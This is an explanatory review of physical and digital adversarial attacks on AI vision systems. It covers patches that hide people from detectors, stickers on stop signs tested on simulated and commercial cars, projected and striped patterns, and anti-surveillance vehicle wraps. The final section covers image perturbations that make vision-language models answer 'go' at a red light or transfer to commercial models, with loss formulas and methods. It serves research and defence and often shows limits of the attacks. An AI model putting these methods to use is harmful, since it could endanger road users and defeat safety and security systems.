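YOLOv2, the detector that Thys and colleagues attacked, divides the image into a grid with one cell for every 32 by 32 pixels and predicts five boxes per cell. An image of 416 by 416 pixels therefore yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes. Each has a position, a size, an objectness score (the probability that it contains any object) and a score for each class. The system discards boxes with low scores, then removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps only the more confident of two heavily overlapping boxes.

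Thys and colleagues minimised the highest objectness score in the image. Suppose three boxes around a person score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the detector's threshold is 0.4. Lowering only the first box's score would achieve little, because the other two would still be above the threshold. Minimising the highest score lowers the 0.9 first. Once it falls below 0.7, the second box has the highest score, so the optimisation starts lowering that one. The attack succeeds only when no box scores above 0.4.

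They also tried minimising the score for the class "person", and the product of the two scores. Attacks on the class score tended to turn the person into something else, and one patch came to look like a teddy bear, both to the detector and to the eye. On the test images of INRIA, a set of photographs of pedestrians, the share of people that YOLOv2 still found was:

| Patch | People still detected |
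|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Minimises the class score | 77.58% |
| Minimises the product of both scores | 39.31% |
| Minimises objectness | 26.46% |

The figure for no patch is 100% because the researchers used the detector's own output on clean images as the correct answer. Most later studies of person detection do the same. The row for random noise matters more because it shows how many detections disappear just from covering part of the body.

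These figures come from patches pasted into images with random rotation, scaling, noise and lighting. Thys and colleagues also printed a patch about 40 centimetres square and filmed people holding it. It often hid them from the detector, provided they held it near the middle of the body, where it had been during optimisation. They gave no success rate for the printed version.

More recent attacks target several stages of the detector at once. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, minimise the sum of three losses. The first is the average confidence of all "person" boxes above a confidence threshold. The second multiplies each box's confidence by its overlap with the person's true position, so the attack can lower the loss by shifting the box as well as by reducing its confidence. The third applies to pairs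 of confident boxes and increases with their overlap and the product of their confidences.

Yan and colleagues say that the third loss makes boxes suppress one another, but the formula does not obviously do this. Minimising the loss pushes boxes apart, and boxes that don't overlap survive non-maximum suppression. Removing any one of the three losses weakened the attack in their tests, so the third does contribute, perhaps only because it also lowers both confidences.

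A patch can hide objects it doesn't touch. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a patch that can make a detector miss everything in a picture from anywhere in the frame. It reports that patches trained on YOLO cut the detector's mean average precision (mAP), the average precision averaged over all classes, from 65.70% to 0.02%. Detectors use an object's surroundings to help recognize it, so a strong pattern elsewhere in the frame can make them miss it.

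### What carries the pattern

A flat sticker on a rigid object is the easiest case, because it appears in photographs as only a tilted rectangle. Eykholt and colleagues put one sticker on a microwave oven, and Inception-v3 classified the oven as a phone in nine of ten photographs.

Clothing and accessories move with the wearer. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022, updated in 2025) traces wearable attacks on face recognition back to printed spectacle frames made in 2016, which either hid the wearer's identity or imitated someone else's. Hats, stickers and make-up followed. Fabric also folds, so designers of adversarial T-shirts add simulated creases to the random views.

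To test the attack on pedestrians, Yan and colleagues had volunteers wear printed patches 24 centimetres square, and ran 20 trials at each of nine combinations of distance and angle. The patches worked better at 1 to 1.5 metres than at half a metre, and best when the wearer faced the camera. Yan and colleagues call 1.5 metres long range, but surveillance cameras are usually much further away.

An adversarial texture can instead cover an object's whole surface, so that it can fool a classifier from any side. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with colours optimised for the class "rifle" and a baseball with colours optimised for "espresso", then photographed each 100 times from many directions. Inception-v3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong class in 16 and a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, another wrong class in 31 and a baseball in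 10. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Unlike a patch, these textures had to stay close to the original colours, which limited the visible change.

An ordinary patch is garish, and a guard might notice it. An attacker can instead keep the pattern close to a chosen picture, as Brown and colleagues did with a tie-dye peace sign, or search only among images that a generative network can produce, so that the patch looks like a natural picture. Either restriction leaves fewer patterns to choose from. Yan and colleagues compared NAP, a patch of the second kind, with the unrestricted patch of Thys and colleagues in digital tests on eight detectors. NAP was weaker on every one. YOLOv3 had an mAP of 34.93% under NAP and 13.89% under the unrestricted patch. For Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, the figures were 42.47% and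 39.41%.

An attacker can also project a patch onto an object, which leaves no trace once the projector is off. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) describes PAPLA, a system that optimises the patch through the projector. It projects a pattern on the object, photographs the scene, updates the pattern from the photograph and repeats, so every round includes the real surface and the real camera. In one demonstration with NAP, Faster R-CNN detected a cup with a confidence of 1.0. Pasting the patch in digitally lowered this to 0.4, a printed sticker left it at 1.0, and the projected version made the detector miss the cup.

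The researchers repeated the attack outdoors on a parked car and a stop sign. The attack needs a stationary target, a clear line of sight and a suitable surface. It works better on light colours and with a stronger projector, and ambient light also affects the result. These constraints make projection a much more limited threat than it appears from a single demonstration.

Cameras can detect infrared light that people cannot see. A survey by Wei and colleagues lists a hat with infrared lamps that fooled face recognition without touching the face. It also lists three light-based attacks on traffic signs, two classified as black-box (2023 and 2024) and one as white-box (2021). Infrared attacks avoid the trade-off between strength and appearance that limits printed patterns, but they depend on the camera, since a filter in front of the sensor can block the light.

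### How much a patch loses outside the computer

Biton and colleagues measured the loss directly. They made patches for five objects (a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant) using two attacks from a public software library at its default settings. They tested each patch both pasted into a photograph and printed as a sticker on an industrial machine worth about $35,000. The camera stood half a metre away and was the same one they had used for the optimisation.

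| Detector and attack | Mean confidence, no patch | Patch pasted in | Patch printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, DPatch | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN, Robust DPatch | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

Pasting the patch lowered the mean confidence by 0.31 and printing it by 0.07, so more than three quarters of the effect disappeared. Results varied by object. With YOLOv3, the printed patch lowered confidence for the cup from 0.97 to 0.58 but raised it for the plant from 0.81 to 0.87.

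Biton and colleagues' figures support a claim only about two attacks at default settings, which is narrower than their conclusion that attackers must optimise patches in the physical world to be sure of success. Athalye and colleagues modelled printing errors, lighting and camera noise during the optimisation. The classifier they attacked assigned the target class to their simulated objects in 83.4% of views, and to the two objects they printed in 82% and 59% of photographs. A classifier is an easier target than a detector, and two objects are a small sample. Even so, the gap between simulated and printed results probably depends a great deal on how much of the process from printer to sensor the attacker has modelled.

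Part of the gap comes from ink. Biton and colleagues report that 99.34% of pixels differed between a digital patch and a photograph of its print, but this count includes differences of a single step out of 255. Two photographs of an unchanged laboratory scene, taken 30 seconds apart, differed in 78.26% of their pixels. The largest difference is more informative, averaging 221 steps between patch and print and 75 steps between two photographs of the same scene. Variation of that size would be much larger than a change of 8/255 at the pixels where it occurs.

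A patch covers fewer camera pixels as it gets farther away, so its fine detail blends together. A patch 90 pixels wide at 2 metres is only 20 pixels wide at 9 metres, with about a twentieth of the area. Bagley and colleagues tried to preserve the pattern by building it from superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with the same colour. To compare patches fairly, they showed them on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, which kept the pose, clothing and position constant. Between 2 and 9 metres, all the optimised patches tended to weaken with distance, but with large, unexplained spikes. The superpixel patches did better than the patch by Thys and colleagues at most distances.

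They also turned the figures up to 45 degrees to either side. The patches tended to work best head-on and sometimes still worked at the extremes. With real people, who moved and turned, neither design hid the person in most of the positions tested. A screen emits its own light and needs no ink, so these results leave out the printing losses that Biton and colleagues measured.

Lighting changes every colour in the patch, and the camera changes them again. Its processor adjusts the white balance, sharpens edges and compresses the file, and camera models differ in how they do this. Woo and Lee cite earlier work in which the choice of camera strongly affected whether an attack was stable. An attacker who has tested a patch with one camera can't be sure it will work with another.

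The gap can also change which design is best. Woo and Lee attacked a YOLOv3 detector adapted to find cars from above, using either one sheet of about one square metre on a car's roof or long strips on the ground beside it. In digital tests, three strips around the car were the most effective, lowering its objectness by 85.51% on average. Outdoors, the roof patch was stronger and more reliable, leaving the car with between 0.197 and 0.343 of its normal objectness score. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof patch always being visible. The three strips together had almost twice the roof patch's area, so size does not explain the result.

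Adding simulated weather to the random views did not reliably make the patches more robust and sometimes made them worse. The researchers had also expected this to help, because aerial cameras photograph the ground through a lot of air. EOT has to find a pattern that works in every sampled condition, so including rare conditions can make the patch less effective in ordinary ones.

### Patches made for one detector and used on another

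An attacker usually can't inspect the detector behind a camera, so they must optimise the patch on a surrogate. Bagley and colleagues trained patches on YOLOv2, then tested seven other detectors on pedestrian photographs with the patches pasted in. The table gives the average precision that remained.

| Detector | Random pattern | Patch of Thys and colleagues | Superpixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|
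| YOLOv2 (surrogate) | 92.23% | 24.97% | 16.28% |
| YOLOv5n (smallest) | 91.89% | 34.55% | 33.91% |
| YOLOv5s | 93.75% | 33.25% | 44.20% |
| YOLOv5m | 96.69% | 74.14% | 66.48% |
| YOLOv5l | 86.45% | 75.29% | 69.14% |
| YOLOv5x (largest) | 88.40% | 80.65% | 77.83% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.54% | 72.55% | 71.11% |
| DETR (a transformer) | 77.68% | 51.22% | 50.61% |

Transfer was good to the two smallest models related to the surrogate but poor to the largest, where the superpixel patch lowered the score by only about ten points more than a random pattern did. A random pattern alone lowered DETR's score by 22 points, so the patch's design explains only part of DETR's apparent vulnerability.

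Training a patch on several detectors at once helps it transfer to others, as it does for classifiers. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch called AdvAD on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting the weight of each during training. They tested it on those two detectors and on SSD, which they had not used in training. On MS-COCO, a large general collection of photographs, SSD's mAP was 32.08% with AdvAD, 37.47% with the patch of Thys and colleagues and 52.07% with a plain white square. The white square is the right comparison because the researchers placed every patch over the centre of an object, hiding part of it.

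AdvAD is only about five points less effective against a detector left out of its training. When Zhu and colleagues replaced YOLOv5 in the training pair with SSD, YOLOv5's mAP rose from 23.61% to 28.15%. When they replaced Faster R-CNN instead, its mAP rose from 29.27% to 33.87%. These small losses suggest that the joint optimisation finds patterns that quite different detectors are sensitive to. The smoothness term also seems to matter here. Without it, Faster R-CNN's mAP was 37.81%, while the results for the other two detectors hardly changed.

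Yan and colleagues report even stronger transfer, with mAP below 45% for every pairing of eight detectors. The paper's table and text are inconsistent about which detector was the surrogate and which the target, so it is unclear which patches transferred best. The comparison also lacks a plain patch as a control, so some of the drop in mAP may come from covering the person.

Different papers report different figures for the same attack. Yan and colleagues found a remaining precision of 5.66% when they tested the patch of Thys and colleagues on YOLOv2, while Bagley and colleagues found 24.97% with the same detector and pedestrian photographs. Patch size, placement and training all affect the result, so a ranking is reliable only within one study.

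All these transfer figures are digital. In a physical attack on an unfamiliar detector, a patch loses effectiveness because of both the new detector and the camera, and few studies have measured the two together. Zhu and colleagues describe consistently high success with printed patches, but they give only example photographs and no success rates. Bagley and colleagues also tested physical transfer and wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported". If other groups also leave out their failures, published results overstate how easily patches transfer in the physical world.

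## What these attacks do to systems in use

When a detector misses a stop sign in one video frame, the car runs the sign only if later stages fail to correct the error. Software tracks objects from frame to frame, compares the camera with other sensors and plans a response, and a person may check the result. Most published attack success rates are for the detector alone.

### Between the detector and the harm

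Even the detector's score can make a patch look more dangerous than it is. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows images in which a patch cut mean average precision almost to zero, although the detector still found part of every person. The usual rule accepts a box only if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box around the upper 40% of a person has an IoU of 0.4 and counts as a miss, even though a car would probably still brake for the person.

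Cao and colleagues count a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches them. By this measure, their own patch succeeded on up to 52% of images when they tested it on an unfamiliar detector. An image counts as a success if even one person in it is hidden, so crowded scenes raise the figure.

The next stage is tracking. A tracker starts following an object after a few consecutive detections and drops it after a set number of consecutive misses, so the car keeps responding to a sign that the detector has briefly lost. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, took one setting from Baidu's driving system Apollo, which needs 4 detections to start a track and 6 misses to drop it. Another, from a research paper, waits for 40 misses. If an attack hides a sign in 60% of frames, independently of one another, the chance that six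 particular frames in a row all miss it is

0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05

If a detector misses an object in 98% of frames and each frame is independent, the chance that it misses the object in every frame is 0.89 over six frames but 0.45 over forty. Real misses tend to cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so long runs of misses are more common than this calculation suggests. Tracking can also amplify an error. With Apollo's setting, four false detections create a tracked object that persists through up to five frames in which the attack fails.

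A second sensor helps if the attack doesn't affect it. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organisation RAND point out in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US Department of Defense, that a printed patch over a target would not fool radar imaging. But the system must combine its sensors well. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, with no attacker involved. The car had lidar, radar and a camera, but its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each change erased her tracking history, so the car could not predict that she would cross its path.

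Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that sensor fusion and route planning can amplify a perception error. They see a greater risk in end-to-end designs, where camera images may control the vehicle's behaviour directly.

The car's planning determines when a detection error matters. At 30 miles an hour, the simulated car in the study by Wang and colleagues needed about 15 metres to stop. An attack that hides a sign only within that distance is too late if the car is already braking, while hiding it only at 40 metres leaves the car time to detect the sign later. The attack has to work from the point where the detector would normally find the sign to the point where the car must brake.

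Human review catches false alarms better than omissions. In RAND's military scenario, analysts check the targets that the software flags, so they never see the ones it misses. Police use of number-plate readers has the same gap. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* quotes advice that officers should compare the plate in an alert with the one they are looking for, but a missed car produces no alert. A driver is a better safeguard, because a person can still read a stop sign with a few stickers on it.

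### Stop signs in a driving simulator

Wang and colleagues tested how these stages work together. They printed stop signs altered by the attacks and filmed them from the driving lane at distances from 45 to 4 metres. They measured how often four detectors missed the sign at each distance and fed those rates into a simulator. The simulated car had a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and the speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour.

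Five combinations of attack and detector hid the stop sign about 45% of the time on average, but none made the car cross the stop line. The tracker had usually picked up the sign before the car came within braking distance.

The highest detector-level rate, 71.2%, also needs to be compared with a baseline. It came from using RP2, the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, against YOLOv2. YOLOv2 never detected even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the same distances as the attack result, it missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, so the attack added less than five percentage points.

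The researchers then redesigned the attacks for the whole car. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the image with size

s = L·f / D

where f is the camera's focal length. For a car moving at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has size s is proportional to 1/s². The car therefore sees many more small signs than large ones, whereas earlier attacks had sampled all sizes equally. The redesigned attacks used the realistic mix of sizes and concentrated on distances at which a miss could still change the outcome. FTE, in the table, is another published attack on sign detectors.

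| Attack and detector | Sign missed, all distances | Sign missed, critical distances | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2, original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% |
| RP2 on YOLOv2, redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE on YOLOv3, original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLOv3, redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE on YOLOv5, original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% |
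| FTE on YOLOv5, redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The redesigned figures leave out speeds at which the car also ran unaltered signs. The 10% result needed an extra smoothness term in the attack's loss.

The zero violation rates for the original attacks depend on the car's settings. When Wang and colleagues varied the tracker and the braking strength at 35 miles an hour, the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 18% of runs on average, and the redesigned version in about 98%. In the pedestrian tests, an existing adversarial T-shirt design led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned version in 82%. All these attacks were white-box, so the results show what a well-informed attacker might achieve if the car's detector were one of these public models.

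### Road signs and commercial cars

Attackers can't download the detectors that commercial cars use. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported an early success, in which black-box signs consistently fooled one car's recognition system in real driving conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Ningfei Wang of the University of California, Irvine, led both this study and the simulator study.

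The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They list five possible models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but don't identify which four they used or match results to models. Two of the cars recognised stop signs, three recognised speed limits, and one recognised both. The researchers reproduced three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, optimising each on YOLOv5 and on Faster R-CNN. They put the printed stickers on real signs and drove past each sign three times.

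An attack counted as successful if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it. Of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate model, car and sign, 28 failed on every run.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Success on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 10% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0% |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

Both successful combinations targeted the same car's stop-sign recognition and worked on all three runs. FTE, which had the best published record, including a success against an unnamed commercial vehicle, failed on all four cars. So a published attack can reliably defeat a product that the attack's designers never had access to, but its success on academic models is a poor guide to which products it will defeat.

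Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is one reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These three stored the sign's position until they had passed it, whereas an ordinary tracker typically keeps an object for less than three seconds.

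With this kind of memory, a hiding attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. An attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once. If the approach has m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability x, independently, then

chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

For x = 0.5 and m = 5, the first formula gives about 3% and the second about 97%. Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of these formulas to their measurements on academic models. The average success rate of white-box RP2 fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, and that of SIB from 87.1% to 45.1%. A false-sign attack from the SIB paper reached 87.6% by the new measure, and 64.2% on unfamiliar models. They did not test false signs, the more favourable case for an attacker, on the four cars.

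However, memory can't explain the differences between the cars. The attacks fooled only one car, which did store sign positions, while the only car that didn't store them resisted every attack. Poor transfer to an unknown model probably mattered at least as much as memory.

For safety, the cars also moved at only 5 miles an hour, on a rooftop car park in bright sunshine. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles an hour. A slow car has many more chances to detect and store the sign, so the test may understate how often these attacks would work on a road. The test recorded what the dashboards displayed and didn't check whether a car would fail to stop.

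### Stripes that change apparent distance

In September 2026, researchers at the University of Florida reported an attack on depth perception. Stereo systems estimate distance by finding the same point in the images from two cameras and measuring how far it has shifted between them, a quantity called disparity. For cameras a distance B apart,

depth = f·B / disparity

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.2 metres apart, a disparity of 20 pixels means the object is 10 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match a stripe to its neighbour, measure a disparity of 25 pixels, and place the object at 8 metres. A match in the other direction gives a disparity of 15 pixels and a distance of about 13.3 metres.

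The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which a team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and tested its defences on a real vehicle at a closed site.

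The university's announcement mentions no gradient calculation. The pattern is regular, and the weakness also affects conventional algorithms, which have no trained weights to attack. Striped fences can cause the same error by accident, so manufacturers have reason to fix the weakness even if nobody attacks. The announcement gives no error rates, and the team is due to present the full study in November.

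### The patterned Toyota and the Flock camera

Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that record passing vehicles and make the records searchable. In August 2026 Bill Swearingen, a security professional, worked with the YouTube channel Donut Media to cover a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drive it past a live Flock camera. It was the first public test of his project, noRecognition, and he presented it at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. According to Bitdefender, a security company, the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing, although Swearingen said the wheels had been a challenge.

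His system tests a pattern on detection software, changes it if the software still detects the object, and tests again, using reinforcement learning to guide the changes. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports his claims that he ran about 31 million tests and found patterns that between them defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, a Czech article on the test, reports that the project says no single pattern yet defeats them all.

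The public physical evidence is one test on one camera. Centrum.cz reported that nobody had published an independent audit, the raw logs or a complete video. Swearingen's statement that "we proved it was effective" goes well beyond this evidence. A convincing test would involve driving the same car past the same camera many times, with and without the pattern, and comparing the logs.

That comparison matters because Flock cameras also fail without an attack, so a single missing record could come from the pattern or from an ordinary fault. A group removed one of these cameras from a road, copied its data and gave the copy to the news outlets Wired and 404 Media. According to their report, as relayed in The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026), about 21 days of logs contained some 27,000 errors from a lack of storage space, along with crashes and reboots. The software had also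 cropped bumper stickers and a flag patch as if they were number plates.

According to the same report, the camera takes roughly 28 to 100 photographs when something moves into view and looks for vehicles, people, bicycles and plates. Flock's servers then identify the plate number and the model of car. If a pattern had a 90% chance of hiding the car in each photograph, independently of the others, it would have only about a 5% chance of hiding it in all 28. The camera also looks for the number plate separately, and a pattern on the bodywork leaves the plate readable.

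Flock responded to the report on the dismantled camera by saying that removing or tampering with its cameras is illegal, and that the group had not used the company's channel for reporting security problems. In that response, Flock did not address whether Swearingen's pattern works.

Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their software on them, according to Fast Company Middle East. This may keep the patterns useful for longer, but it prevents independent testing. The project sells patterned clothing, and Centrum.cz reports that its crowdfunding campaign raised over $40,000 against a goal of $5,000. The test on the Yaris gives little indication of how well the patterns work on clothing.

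### Face recognition in service

A face-recognition system turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for known people. It reports a match if the similarity between two lists is above a threshold. An attacker who wants to avoid recognition only has to reduce the similarity to their own record below that threshold. Impersonating someone is usually harder, since it requires raising the similarity to one particular record above it. A phone or a bank may also check for depth, movement or infrared reflection, and may lock the account after a few failures.

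MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has used a printed attack against a commercial face-identification service. It describes the exercise in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its team used a valid account to query the service, optimised a physical pattern on a substitute model, and caused the misidentifications it wanted. This is evidence that a printed pattern optimised on one model can transfer to a commercial product, but one exercise doesn't show how often such attacks succeed across services.

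ATLAS also lists a more direct attack in China, in which two people defeated the face check of a government tax service and collected about $77 million through false invoices. They bought face photographs, turned them into videos with blinking and other movements, and used modified phones to feed the videos to the service in place of the camera's picture. The model recognised the faces correctly, but the service accepted the videos as live camera footage. Training the model to resist adversarial patterns would not have prevented the fraud.

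### Files and messages that still have to work

Malware detectors face attackers every day, but an attacker can't alter a program as freely as a photograph, because byte values in a program are codes, and a small numerical change can have a large effect on what the program does. Raising a pixel from 116 to 117 makes it slightly brighter, while the same change to a byte of machine code for common PC processors can turn "jump if equal" into "jump if not equal", which reverses a decision in the program.

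Neural malware detectors that read raw bytes usually convert each byte into a list of learned numbers, called an embedding. An attacker can use a gradient to adjust the embedding, but the result generally doesn't correspond to any real byte. Replacing it with the nearest valid one may lose the benefit or break the program. If the detector instead uses features such as file size or imported functions, the attacker has to find a real file with the desired combination, and the features often depend on one another.

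Attackers therefore change parts of the file that don't affect what it does. They can append data that never runs, fill unused space between sections, or add harmless text. A gradient can still help choose the added content, as it did in the PDF attack of Biggio and colleagues, which could only add keywords. The attacker then has to run the file to check that it still works. Even appending data can have side effects, such as invalidating a digital signature.

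Spam and phishing messages that evade a filter must still persuade their readers, and the link must lead to a page that looks genuine. To get past the filter, an attacker can add ordinary words to dilute suspicious ones, put text in an image, or alter a logo slightly. Readers may not notice changes in an email that would be obvious in a photograph.

In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber studied Cylance's antivirus software and found that its model was strongly biased towards content from a particular video game. When they appended text strings from the game to malware, the product accepted malicious files that it had previously blocked. The strings never ran, so the malware still worked.

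In the other case, security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers exploited a Proofpoint email filter that included its scores in message headers. They collected the scores, trained a copy of the filter, and used the copy as a surrogate in a transfer attack to find words that improved a message's rating. Both groups of researchers relied on information that the products exposed, and both disclosed their findings. The two cases show that commercial filters were vulnerable, but not that criminals used the same methods.

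### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics to defeat machine learning systems, and that security teams have therefore given adversarial defences low priority. In one of the paper's industry case studies, phishing pages used tricks such as blurred or cropped logos to get past a commercial detector that compared their appearance with that of genuine sites. These evasion attacks depended more on understanding what the detector did than on access to its weights.

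There is good evidence that simple methods are common and often sufficient, but much weaker evidence of how rare sophisticated ones are. An investigator who finds an altered logo can't always tell whether a person chose the change by eye or a program searched for it, and an attack that fully succeeds may leave no record to study. Automated search also keeps getting easier, as the low query counts on commercial image services show.

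In a RAND study of military use, Zhang and colleagues attached patches to a Jeep, filmed it from a drone, and tested the patches against three detectors whose weights they knew. In digital tests the patches cut detection almost to zero. Outdoors they stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. For surveillance from realistic distances, the researchers estimate that an attacker might need patches at least the size of football fields, which would rule out using them on moving vehicles.

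They also calculate that an attack that succeeds in 99% of frames would still leave a vehicle visible once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. A tracker could build a usable route from those detections, although the estimate again assumes that failures are spread evenly over time.

Simpler methods often did more damage than gradient-based attacks. A speaker-recognition system identified 82% of voice clips correctly. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which adds computed noise to the recording, reduced this to 70%, while ordinary static reduced it to 56% and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The comparison somewhat favours the simple methods, because Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to mislead speech transcription, but the RAND team used it against speaker recognition.

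Physical conditions hindered attackers more than a lack of information about the model did. In RAND's test on a small image classifier, accuracy fell from 73% to 8% when the attacker knew everything about the model, and to 18% when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. The study covers physical attempts to hide objects. It leaves out decoys meant to overwhelm analysts with false alarms, and attackers who have broken into the network and can alter the images directly.

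Researchers carried out the commercial car tests, the Florida experiments and the Flock drive as demonstrations, and the enemy state in RAND's scenario is hypothetical. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) reports that opponents of the cameras are physically damaging them, and that at least 100 cities have switched off such cameras or cancelled contracts, according to the campaign group DeFlock.

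## Attacks through the camera on vision-language models and robots

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question, and answers in words. Researchers have begun using such models to make decisions for cars and drones, and related models move robot arms. An attacker who alters the camera's view may therefore influence what the machine does.

### From pixels to words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. A vision-language model adds an image encoder, a network that divides an image into small squares and computes a list of numbers for each. A projection layer converts these lists into the same format as the word tokens. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 14 by 14, gives 16 × 16 = 256 image tokens. The language model receives these along with the question and computes a score for every token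 in its vocabulary. In the simplest setting, it outputs the highest-scoring token, adds it to the text and repeats.

An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, but image tokens vary smoothly with the pixels. Every calculation from the pixels to the scores has a slope, so the chain rule gives a gradient for the whole path. Picking the top token is a jump with no slope, but the attacker doesn't need one there. They fix the answer they want, y₁ to yₙ, and minimise

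L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | image, question, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Developers use the same loss to train language models, but the attacker changes only the pixels.

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a tutorial from January 2026, demonstrates an evasion attack on PaliGemma 2, an open model that joins the image encoder SigLIP to the language model Gemma 2. The image shows a red traffic light, and the question is always "should I stop or go?" The attacker knows the model's weights and the question, and uses PGD to alter the image so that the score of "go" rises relative to "stop". After 4 of 20 steps, "stop" still scored higher, at 13.1 to 11.8 for "go". By step 8, "go" scored 13.3 and "stop" 9.1. At the end, "go" scored 13.7 and "stop" 5.6.

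The worst error a classifier with only those two classes could have made was to answer "go". But PaliGemma 2 can output any token in its vocabulary, and the same attack aimed at "eject" made it output "eject". Software that acts on the answer can reject unrecognised commands, but that check can't catch a wrong "go", because "go" is a valid command.

NVIDIA also confined the change to a white square, to imitate a sticker. The patch was so sensitive to placement and lighting that it would probably fail in the street unless the attacker used EOT, which averages over random views. Computer-use agents, which operate a computer by looking at screenshots, are easier targets in this respect because an attacker who buys a banner advert controls part of the screenshot without having to print the patch or rely on a camera to capture it.

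### From open models to commercial ones

To attack a commercial model, researchers usually work on open image encoders such as CLIP, which its developers trained to match pictures with captions. They choose a target picture and alter the source image until several encoders give the two similar features:

minimise Σ [1 − cos(fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x_target))], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where fₘ is the m-th encoder and cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The attack needs no language model at all. If the commercial model's encoder responds to the same features, its language model will describe the target picture.

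*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which matches local regions as well as overall content, and reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that matches groups of image tokens and varies brightness and colour balance during optimisation. Jia, Qin and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier transfer attacks on both open and commercial models. In their examples, commercial models gave answers related to the target picture when asked to describe the altered image.

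These changes are sometimes visible. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test in which people judged about 30% of M-Attack's images to be altered when ε was 16/255, twice the usual budget.

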